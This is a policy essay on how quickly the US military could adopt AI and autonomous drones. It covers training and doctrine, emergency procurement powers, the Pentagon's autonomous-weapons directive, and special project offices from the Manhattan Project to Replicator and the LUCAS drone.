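The case shows how a service can fit a new tool to an old role. The brigade in Iraq had worked out which mix of aircraft suited each mission, whereas those running the later programme started with the helicopter and looked for ways a drone could help its pilot. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, recalls that infantry units had valued the drone as a lookout, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Prejudice explains only part of the contrast, since the infantry had given the Shadow a job it could do. Giving drones to a separate branch might not have worked better. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) warns against developing them in isolation or treating them as helpers for existing arms, and says the Army made both mistakes with aeroplanes and tanks a century ago.

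The programme also continued for years after its users knew it was failing, because the people who could have reported the failure had careers that depended on its success. An urgent order to adopt AI could make this problem worse. The more a government wants to hear that its forces are using AI, the more reason each commander has to report that they are, and the government might take much longer to discover that the system is not being used.

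### Training, doctrine and trust

Even willing units need time to learn. US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before they are allowed to fly real missions. Courses for small drones are much shorter. The one the Army launched in 2025 lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps's six courses each last between two and fifteen days. According to Steckler, Ukrainian soldiers told an interviewer that pilots need about three months to become minimally effective with a first-person-view drone, which they steer through its onboard camera. The American courses may therefore be short partly because they leave much of the learning for later.

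Training capacity matters as much as course length. The Army's three-week drone course had 28 soldiers in its August 2025 class and runs six times a year, so at that size it would train fewer than 170 people annually. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. More instructors and practice ranges would close much of this gap, and AI guidance that makes drones easier to fly could shorten the courses.

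Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to write a new manual and teach it to a whole army. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine. The record is fuller for a simpler change, the Army's new fitness test. In 2013 the Army began developing a replacement for its test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It tried out a new version in 2017 and made it official in 2022, but problems continued and Congress became involved. The Army introduced another version in June 2025.

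Steckler concludes that if replacing a fitness test takes twelve years, changing how the military fights will be harder still. The comparison probably exaggerates the delay, because the Army was under no pressure from an enemy to replace the old test. Most of the time went on research, trials, logistical problems and disagreement, which suggests that writing was a small part of the job. AGI could help with the research far more than with the disagreement.

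Doctrine is also useful partly because it stays the same. Posen has argued more recently, as the Niskanen Center reports, that armed forces adopt doctrines to reduce uncertainty. Soldiers who have never met can work together if they have learned the same procedures, which would be difficult if each unit rewrote them whenever its software improved. AGI might draft an excellent manual overnight, but thousands of units would still have to switch to it at roughly the same time. They might also need different equipment, posts and buildings. Doctrine is only the first of eight headings on the Pentagon's standard checklist for changing how it fights. The Replicator drone programme delivered weapons without new doctrine, so units received them with no guidance on how to use them.

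Individual commanders can also delay change. In 2024, while US Navy ships were fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen, the captain of one warship postponed installing an AI-based software update that was ready, because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler, who learned of this in a single interview, blames the lack of doctrine and training. But the captain may have been prudent, since the middle of a naval campaign is a bad time to discover a fault in new software.

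Morgan Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, thinks the Pentagon should respect this kind of doubt. Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official, wants it to use AI now for jobs such as logistics, but to delay reorganising the forces around AI until operators trust the technology. His main cautionary example is from the 1950s, when the Army replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" formations designed for a battlefield with small nuclear weapons. Such weapons proved politically unusable, and the new battle groups were too small for prolonged fighting. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had.

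Some of Plummer's case depends on the weaknesses of AI in 2025. He points out that language models invented facts and marines in a cardboard box got past an autonomous weapon's sensors. AGI would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but operators would still need evidence of this, and they would have to collect some of it by using the AGI.

### Does culture really delay change for decades?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Culture Does Matter* (1999) supports the view that military culture changes slowly. It argues that culture may be the most important factor in peacetime innovation, and that culture almost always results from long-term factors that people can rarely measure. This difficulty of measurement makes it easy to blame culture for any delay, so readers should treat that explanation with caution.

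Army aviation's culture seems slow to change, but the Army's leaders did not have to wait for a new generation of officers before ordering a shift towards drones. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran Army aviation's training centre, resisted buying more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms". In October 2025 Major General Clair Gill, who then held the same post, said that everything the Army was flying would be around for a long time. Yet the Army's recent restructuring halves the number of Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack*, and gives priority to drones. Steckler adds that the Army is cutting 6,500 aviation posts over two years. The order alone cannot make the remaining units good at using drones.

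Ukraine provides stronger evidence that a service can change fast. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that Rosen correctly described how armies innovated in the industrial age, but that the limits he put on the speed of innovation no longer apply. When the full-scale war began in 2022, Ukrainian units improvised with commercial drones. About two years later, in February 2024, Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch. Many of the ideas came from volunteers and small units, and a unit led by Robert Brovdi became the model for the drone forces.

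Zhuiko's example is less favourable to a peacetime government. Ukraine had been at war since 2014 and was fighting for its survival, yet its leaders initially doubted the value of cheap drones. The creation of a new branch is also easier to date than a change in how the rest of an army fights. Still, two years is far less than a generation, and the Pentomic Army suggests that even peacetime forces can reorganise within about ten years, though the changes are not always wise.

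The quick changes in these cases were mostly ones that a leader could order, such as disbanding formations, or ones whose value soldiers could see in combat. Changing who gets promoted, how honestly officers report failure and how they see their branch's purpose has taken much longer. A delay of decades is plausible for a service that nobody is pressing to change. But a government willing to dismiss generals and break up units could probably get a particular AI system into regular use in a few years, even if the service's culture took far longer to change.

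### Would a force of machines need the same consent?

All four theories concern organisations of people with careers, habits and loyalties. A force of autonomous drones might need far fewer people. Once engineers had trained one drone's software, they could copy it to all the others without running courses or persuading pilots. A single update could give the whole force new tactics, which would remove much of the delay in teaching doctrine. Steckler's point that hundreds of thousands of junior leaders must believe in a new weapon would then be much less relevant.

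No army has reached that stage. Steckler expects that even if autonomy reduced the number of operators per drone, a huge fleet would need more engineers, maintainers and mission planners. Current Pentagon policy also requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. How long commanders take to make that judgment depends heavily on their orders. Pilots remember waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

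The remaining opposition might come from senior officers, because a force with few human operators would threaten the posts and budgets of those who command people. These officers have more influence than drone crews, but there are fewer of them, and a head of government can usually replace them, as happened to the Air Force's leaders in 2008.

An AI planning tool is easier to acquire, but as long as it only advises, its influence depends on whether commanders trust it. A commander who doubts its plan can ignore it and carry on as before.

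## What emergency powers can and cannot suspend

A government in a hurry would probably start by removing rules, since it can do that with a signature but can't make a commander trust an AI's plan that way. In the United States, only Congress can change or suspend statutory rules, although it often writes in exceptions for officials to use. The Pentagon can waive its own non-statutory rules. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency gains only the special powers that Congress has put into other laws, not a general power to set laws aside, and he has to name the powers he is using.

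The Supreme Court enforced a similar limit in 1952, during the Korean War. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would cut off supplies to the troops. Eight weeks later, the Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so, because no law authorised it.

### The wartime model

The broadest American exemption from contracting law was the First War Powers Act, which Roosevelt signed eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It let the president authorise any agency involved in the war to make and change contracts without following the usual contracting laws, and to pay firms in advance. Roosevelt passed the power to the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission, whose buyers largely replaced sealed bids with direct negotiation. Congress still banned contracts that paid a firm its costs plus a percentage of them, because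 they gave the firm a reason to raise its costs.

The Second War Powers Act, of March 1942, let the president decide which factories received scarce materials, and the War Production Board used this power to share out steel, copper and aluminium. The act also let the government take land at once and settle the price later, as it did for the plutonium works at Hanford in 1943. Neither act let Roosevelt spend money that Congress had not voted.

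The emergency powers in both acts have lapsed, so a president today would have to ask Congress for new ones or use the narrower laws that followed.

### Powers available now

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the nearest successor to the 1942 act. It doesn't require a war, and President Trump invoked it in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators for Covid patients. Under authority delegated by the president, the Pentagon and other departments can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders, and can offer loans, grants and promises to buy in order to expand factories. A shipbuilder competing with data centres for Caterpillar engines could, in principle, get its engines first. But the act does not remove contracting or testing rules, the loans and grants need money from Congress, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

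Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, descends from the 1941 act. It lets the president authorise defence agencies to make, change or pre-pay contracts without regard to other contracting laws, if this would help national defence. Congress made it narrower than the 1941 act. Officials cannot use it to avoid competitive bidding where the law requires bids, and they must notify Congress before large commitments. In practice it has mostly protected companies from losses or unusual risks. In 1971 the Pentagon used it to rewrite Lockheed's loss-making contract for the C-5A transport plane. An AI company that feared being sued over a military accident might want similar protection.

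Other transaction agreements also avoid most contracting law, because legally they are not procurement contracts. The Pentagon can use them for research and prototypes. If companies competed for the prototype and it succeeded, the Pentagon can move to production without a new competition. Usually the project must involve a small business or a company that does little defence work, or else the companies must pay part of the cost. In June 2025, OpenAI received such an agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototype AI tools for the Pentagon.

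Of the emergency powers, rapid acquisition authority relaxes testing the most. Congress created it in 2002 and widened it during the Iraq war, when the Pentagon used it to buy equipment against roadside bombs. The defence secretary or the deputy signs a finding that troops urgently need something, for instance because its absence is costing lives. Officials may then set aside laws and rules on requirements, testing and the choice of supplier. Testers still make a quick assessment, but a bad result need not stop deployment. Congress capped both the existing money the secretary can redirect this way each year and the quantity bought, which cannot exceed a weapon's first small production run. Under these limits, a state could get a few hundred new drones to the front, but hardly a few million.

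The simplest exception allows an agency to buy from a single source when the need is so urgent that a full competition would seriously harm the government. Contracting officers must justify this in writing, and the contract should normally last no more than a year. Poor planning does not count as urgency. Agencies used the exception to buy medical supplies in 2020.

Of these five powers, only Public Law 85-804 depends on a declared national emergency, and the United States has had at least one such emergency in force continuously since 1979. A new declaration would therefore add little to the Pentagon's power to buy things quickly. Money and permission to produce on a large scale are harder to get.

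### What stays in force

The Constitution forbids spending money that Congress has not appropriated. The Pentagon can move a few billion dollars a year between accounts, within limits and with notice to Congress. The Feed and Forage Act of 1861 also lets the armed forces buy food, fuel and medical supplies before Congress has provided the money, but it doesn't cover weapons or software.

Presidents can stretch these limits. In February 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than he wanted. He declared a national emergency and redirected $3.6 billion from military construction projects. Congress voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution. The episode suggests that a determined president could find a few billion dollars for AI software without a new vote. A new drone force would cost much more, and Congress would notice which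 projects had lost funding.

The law also still requires a major weapons programme to complete operational testing before it goes beyond its first small production run. This applies only to programmes above a certain size, and Congress has exempted programmes on the Pentagon's special software route from being classed as major. An AI planning tool could therefore avoid the requirement by taking that route. A cheap drone might stay below the size threshold if the Pentagon bought it in small, separate programmes, but a drone force as large as enthusiasts describe probably would not.

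A government can also weaken the duty without repealing it. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the legal duty remained, the cut could backfire, because major programmes would have to wait for fewer testers.

The U.S. government cannot suspend the law of armed conflict, which binds the country through treaties and custom and is meant for emergencies. This law probably delays acquisition very little. Lawyers have to check that a new weapon can be used lawfully, but most of the law concerns how commanders use weapons.

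### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks.

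The directive is short, but it could still slow down an AGI. An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions or expected targets change so much that the earlier decision no longer covers it, and an AGI might want to make changes that large every week. The directive does not apply to the planning tool, because the tool is not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

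The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate testing rules or the duty to follow the law of war. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (in AGORA, a database of AI laws) requires the defence secretary to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, but Congress has not given itself a veto.

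According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive requires a human to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The text therefore does not support what a Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive is a smaller obstacle to a force of autonomous drones than the official implied. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reads it as showing that the US does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

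In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since it tends to be secretive about the subject. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's weapon review.

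Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the 90-day schedule. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such accidents, so that allies would bar American forces from using their bases. If he is right, a state that skips the review could lose more military power than it gains from the new weapons.

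Congress could take the choice away from the Pentagon by writing the review process into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do this, with requirements for human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it evidently did not see the review as a reason to go slowly. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association, in its summer issue, considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. That delay would matter in combat but would not lengthen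 the years that adoption takes.

### Which delays have a legal cause

The table shows who could remove the legal part of each step, and what would still take time afterwards.

| Step | Who can waive the rules | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Pentagon | Deciding what the force needs |
| Budget request and appropriation | Only Congress, apart from limited transfers | Winning the votes |
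| Contract | The Pentagon, within exceptions made by Congress | Negotiation |
| Development | Not a legal matter | Engineering and prototypes |
| Authority to operate | The Pentagon, though its legal duty to protect its systems remains | Finding and fixing security faults |
| Top Secret clearance | The president and the agencies | Investigating the person |
| Computing site | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | Building and securing the rooms |
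| Review of autonomous weapons | The deputy defence secretary | Testing |
| Operational testing | The Pentagon for small urgent batches, only Congress for full production of major weapons | Trials |
| Production | Mostly not a legal matter | Parts, workers and factories |
| Doctrine and training | Mostly not a legal matter | Learning and persuasion |

The executive branch sets most of the rules for software. The authority to operate is largely the Pentagon's own procedure, and the defence secretary could shorten it without declaring an emergency. Carroll's finding that officials answer for breaches but not for delay helps explain why he has not abolished it. A waiver would have to change who is blamed for a breach, as well as what paperwork is required. The Pentagon's new board for waiving non-statutory rules is an attempt to make such decisions routine.

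Rewriting internal rules also takes some care. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had to reissue his new guidance on buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, which was meant to reform historically slow approval processes (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Officials can sometimes carry out part of a plan that Congress has not authorised. In September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the forces' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation by law. The project's leaders plan to consult Congress by the end of December and to have the command working by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo in which they wrote that, if no legislation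 comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could delegate powers he already holds to the new headquarters, but he could not give it money or powers that only Congress can grant.

### Would a race make governments act?

Some AI-risk writers think competition between states would push governments to use their powers to waive rules. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by a contributor to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, supposes that the United States and China are both close to superintelligence. It argues that if full automation made an economy grow by 50 percent a year and half-hearted automation by 25 percent, delaying by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide".

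The arithmetic gives the argument some force. The faster economy would gain 20 percent on the slower one each year and double its relative size in about four years, which no government could ignore. But the figures describe whole economies after automation has begun, and a gap that opens over several years is a better reason to build factories than to cancel a weapons test this month. The post's author is also sceptical of the fastest timetable, in which AI converts industry in about one year.

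The author's more specific prediction seems stronger. It is that AI's hacking ability will frighten governments before anything else about AI does, and that they will face intense pressure to intervene if AI masters cyberwarfare. A serious cyberattack would be a specific event with identifiable victims, so officials wouldn't need to agree on whether the system that carried it out was AGI. The obvious response would be more software, where they have the most freedom to waive rules.

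AGI may have no such date, because each new model might be somewhat better than the last, with experts disagreeing about whether any of them qualified. Horowitz's objection to a single moment of arrival therefore applies to emergency law as well as to battlefield power. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will form policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including AGI. That committee might judge whether a model qualifies. None of the buying powers described above depends on its opinion, though a secretary could use it to justify an urgent purchase.

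The people who first learn of AGI may also want to keep it secret. A company could have the system for months before releasing it. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a government learned of AGI in secret, it would have to publish any new emergency declaration, and asking Congress for a large sum or a change in the law would alert rivals that something had happened. It could avoid both by using its existing powers and hiding money in classified budgets with the help of a few legislators. That might be enough for a planning tool, but factories making millions of drones would be hard to hide.

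Governments have taken emergency measures in peacetime, usually after visible losses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Two weeks later the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and share prices fell sharply the same day. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. Health experts had been warning about the new coronavirus since January 2020, but President Trump did not declare a national emergency until 13 March, when Americans were dying and markets were falling. Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief two weeks later.

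A rival's achievement can have a similar effect, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did in 1957, and so can a war between other countries. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for Germany's armed forces. Parliament's commissioner for the armed forces later reported that none of the money had reached the troops by the end of 2022. The shock removed the political obstacle to the spending within months, but it did not prevent the delays that followed.

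Expert warnings alone have a poorer record of prompting action, although the border emergency of 2019 shows that a president can also act on evidence that much of Congress rejects. The Pentagon has already responded to competition in AI without waiting for a disaster. In January 2026 Hegseth called for AI adoption at "wartime speed". Americans for Responsible Innovation sees this as part of an effort, spanning two administrations, that treats moving slowly as worse than moving before the safety problems are fully resolved. It adds that Congress is not on the same timetable. So the race argument is fairly convincing for rules that the executive branch controls, but the government would probably need a visible shock to get large-scale new money or an exemption from statutory testing.

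A closer race does not always make emergency measures more useful. The same blog post suggests that if America led by only three months, China might consider striking American data centres. Three months would be enough time to waive the security paperwork for a planning tool and start using it, but not to build a drone force, no matter which laws Congress suspended.

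## Working outside the normal organisation: special projects that succeeded and failed

Waiving a rule leaves the same people in charge, so a government that doubts they will hurry can instead give the job to a separate project office, outside the normal chain of command, set up to deliver one product. The United States built its atomic bomb and its first long-range missiles this way, and people who expect a government to move fast on AGI often think of these projects. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

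Normally, a project needs the agreement of many offices, and each can delay it with little consequence for itself. A project head who can go straight to the president or the defence minister can appeal over their heads, which discourages them from delaying it. Separate money means the project doesn't have to ask the services to give up something of their own, and priority for materials means factories fill its orders first. If the head also chooses the staff and keeps them, the project doesn't lose its best officers to their next posting after two or three years. A narrow product also helps, because everyone can tell whether a bomb works, and an organisation that makes one thing threatens fewer careers than one that sets out to reform an army.

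### The atomic bomb

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge of the project in September. Two days later he asked the head of the War Production Board for the right to give the project's orders the highest priority rating. By Groves's account, the head of the board refused until Groves said he would have to advise Roosevelt to abandon the project because the board would not cooperate.

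The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for, and only a few of their leaders learned about the bomb in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not know which method of making the explosive material would work, so he built plants for several at once. This wasted money but saved him from waiting for the experiments. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, less than three years after he took over, and the bombing of Hiroshima followed three weeks later.

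Very few people had to learn to use the atomic bomb, and the millions of others in the American forces carried on as before. In December 1944 the Army Air Forces created a special unit for it called the 509th Composite Group, with about 1,800 people and fifteen modified B-29 bombers. Specialists from the Manhattan Project travelled to the Pacific with the bombs and assembled them there.

### Missiles and submarines

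The missile programmes had no world war to help them. In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force that it could have an intercontinental missile by about 1960 if it reorganised the work. That summer the Air Force opened a new office in California under Bernard Schriever, a brigadier general. The office was outside the normal organisation, but Schriever still needed approvals from around forty offices, so he and his allies complained to Washington. In September 1955 President Eisenhower gave the missile the highest national priority, and that autumn the Pentagon replaced most of the approvals with a single annual plan and two senior committees. Spending on the Air Force's ballistic missiles passed $1 billion a year by 1957, and the first Atlas missile went on alert in autumn 1959.

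Because Atlas was developed in haste, it was unreliable and slow to fuel, and the Air Force had retired it by 1965. Its replacement, Minuteman, needed even fewer people to operate, since two officers in a bunker could control ten missiles.

The Navy created a Special Projects Office in late 1955, under Rear Admiral William Raborn, to put missiles on submarines. The head of the Navy let Raborn pick his officers and gave him a letter entitling him to call on any part of the Navy for help. The Pentagon approved the missile, Polaris, in December 1956, and the first submarine to carry it left on patrol in November 1960.

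Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, calls Polaris one of the most costly and successful programmes the federal government had ever undertaken, and studies how its supporters managed the politics. The Navy at first had to pay for Polaris largely out of its own budget, so admirals who wanted other ships had a reason to oppose it. Raborn's office persuaded people that its missile was unlike any rival's, brought potential critics into the work, and did not try to take everything it could at once. It also became famous for its management methods, especially PERT, a computerised way of scheduling a project and finding its critical path.

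Booz Allen, the consultancy that helped develop PERT, describes the method as a response to a project with an estimated quarter of a million components. Sapolsky found that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris, but that the myth that it worked did help, and the office cultivated that myth. According to a passage from his book quoted in Laufer (2014), it did not matter whether parts of the system functioned or even existed, as long as certain people believed in them for a while. Meanwhile, the office won its battles for funds and priority, and the auditors left it alone.

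This finding should make readers careful about what they copy from Polaris. Other organisations quickly adopted the charts, but they could not copy Raborn's letter or the fear of Soviet missiles. An AI project office might similarly benefit from a reputation for management by AGI even if the AGI contributed little, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much it had contributed.

Polaris also needed more people than the bomb did. The Navy eventually had 41 Polaris submarines, each with two crews of more than a hundred, or roughly 10,000 sailors in all. But they came from a small, highly selective submarine service, and Raborn's office stayed responsible for the missile after delivery. Its successor still looks after the Navy's Trident missiles.

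These projects are famous partly because they worked. The nuclear-powered bomber, which the Air Force pursued from 1946 and later developed with the Atomic Energy Commission, did not. The effort took about fifteen years and $1 billion, much of that through a special joint office, before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. No such aircraft ever flew. A separate office can reduce the number of people able to block a project, but it doesn't remove technical obstacles such as the weight of a reactor.

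### Project Maven's eight years

Project Maven, the origin of the targeting system that US forces later used in the war with Iran, began as an office of this kind. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a small team under Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan to apply computer vision to drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. By December, special operations units in the Middle East were using the team's first software, and the engineers kept fixing faults as they appeared.

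Maven took much longer to spread beyond those first users. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began building its exercises around Maven in 2020. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over most of the project in 2023, and Maven became a permanent programme with its own budget line late that year. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million to supply the system to several regional commands. A year later the geospatial agency's director said that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January.

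The first users had Maven within eight months, but it took eight years to reach 20,000 users. That is about 1 percent of America's active and reserve forces, although most soldiers have no use for targeting software. Bureaucracy doesn't explain all of the wait. The early software recognised objects poorly, and the language models that later made the system more useful did not exist in 2017. The project also lost a supplier. Steckler recounts that thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's part in Maven, and Google soon said it would not renew the contract.

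Shanahan later directed a larger office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose job was to spread AI through all the forces. He told Steckler that a meeting with the House subcommittee that controls defence spending left him feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The members wanted a line-by-line account of his budget, which is hard to give for a new organisation that needs room to experiment. The Pentagon merged the centre into another office in 2022. Because the centre's task was broader than Maven's, which was limited to one tool for one group of analysts, it had more people to persuade and no single product to show them.

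### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. A small team at the Defense Innovation Unit ran it day to day. By the deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified.

Replicator had access to top leaders and a fairly narrow product, but its own leaders chose not to take control of the rest of the process. In Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), the transcript of a discussion held that August, Aditi Kumar, formerly the unit's second-in-command, said that Hicks blamed the Pentagon's trouble with innovation on culture more than on legal powers or budgets. Each organisation would therefore do its usual job, but faster and with more cooperation. The services would lead the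 buying, the regional commanders would work out how to use the drones, and the research office would plan the tests. Kumar thought that if the unit had done everything itself, the result would not have lasted or changed anyone's habits.

Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) records that the Department of Defense asked in 2023 to move $300 million from other programmes, that Congress provided $200 million for 2024, and that the department requested $500 million for 2025. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that because the money passed through the services, the services could insist on their existing contracts. They said a committee of officers from each branch chose the aircraft, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 apiece and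 had performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine.

T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase, gave a more positive account at Brookings. He said thousands more drones were on contract and still coming off the assembly line when he left, which he counted as success. He also said faster contracting had let the Navy hire new companies to build unmanned boats. Both accounts could be right, since the Navy already wanted an unmanned fleet and other services may have been less willing. Still, Hicks had promised fielded systems, and a drone on contract is only partway through acquisition.

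Some of the delay had little to do with the services. Allen's team spent about six months collecting test data and other records from around the Pentagon for engineers to use in developing autonomy. Steckler adds that a weak industrial base limited output. Kumar recalled that Switchblade production was in single digits before Replicator.

### LUCAS

The attack drone LUCAS reached combat less than a year after SpektreWorks won the contract. This seems to show how quickly a project can move when it avoids the normal bureaucracy, though part of the contrast with Replicator comes from when we start timing each project.

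Michael Horowitz, whose theory explains why armies are slow to adopt innovations, was one of the officials who pushed for LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed-136 drone. He told Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that the United States obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024 and that the idea of copying it reached him that May. The drone was first used in combat 21 months later, in February 2026, within the time Hicks had allowed for Replicator.

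LUCAS may have been part of Replicator. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that LUCAS was selected in 2024 for a Biden-era initiative to field thousands of autonomous weapons by August 2025. That description fits Replicator. The choice was controversial because LUCAS was only a mock-up and beat more mature systems. At Brookings, Kumar mentioned a copy of the Shahed "which we started to work on". LUCAS therefore looks more like one of Replicator's projects that succeeded after the deadline than an example of a rival way to organise a project.

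The two projects differ less in quantity than in reputation. To Vima gives a Pentagon price of $10,000 to $55,000 per drone, so SpektreWorks's $30 million contract would pay for between about 550 and 3,000 drones. That first batch may not have been much bigger than what Replicator delivered.

LUCAS did have advantages. A small team in the Pentagon's research and engineering office designed the drone by taking apart a weapon that already worked, so it had fewer technical problems to solve. Horowitz remembers needing only tens of millions of dollars, but nobody had planned to spend it, and he had to make his case to the services and the Defense Innovation Unit before Hicks agreed that the risk was worth taking. The production money came from a fund for moving finished prototypes into manufacturing. The government owns the design, so it can give the same drawings to several factories. A former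 official told the Journal that the plan was for five manufacturers to make 300 drones a month each.

Current and former officials also credit Defense Secretary Hegseth's decision in August 2025 to scrap the requirements process. That decision could have helped only with the later steps, because the team had designed and selected the drone in 2024.

The other advantage was a customer who needed the weapon and could use it with few people. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first squadron of attack drones on 3 December 2025. DroneXL (2025) describes its operators as a small team under the special operations headquarters for the region. A ship in the Gulf launched one of the drones thirteen days later, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*. The Marine Corps had ordered about 6,000 for the Pacific, but when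 the war with Iran began, they went to Central Command, which could use them without waiting for the whole Marine Corps to be trained.

The conditions were also favourable. An electronic warfare expert told the Journal that there was no meaningful jamming of GPS in the Middle East, but the military expects plenty of it in a war with China. With LUCAS, the Pentagon has proved that it can field a useful weapon quickly, but not yet that the weapon would work against a stronger enemy.

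### The hand-over

Separate offices tend to do well with products that few people operate, and struggle when they have to hand a product to a large force. Three organisations were responsible for Replicator's drones in less than three years. The Pentagon told The Washington Times in November 2025 that the Defense Innovation Unit had passed the portfolio to a new group under Special Operations Command. In June 2026 Hegseth created another office, which absorbed that group, according to DroneXL (2026).

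The hand-over was no simpler for the troops. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over and a year later found Replicator's among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Kumar said that doing the steps in parallel had saved time but created hand-offs between teams that had never dealt with each other. He also said the Pentagon had not decided who would maintain software shared by all the services. David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, argued that training bases need new equipment at the same time as the front, or sometimes earlier. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as open questions for Congress how many operators and what training Replicator's systems would need.

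LUCAS has reached the same point. In October 2026, eight months after the drone's combat debut, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) described the Army's vision for using the drone in the Pacific and Europe as "taking shape".

The mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq from 2007 are an apparent exception. There were thousands of them, and a great many soldiers used them, but driving a heavier truck did not require those soldiers to fight in a new way. The number of machines matters less than how many people have to change their work and by how much.

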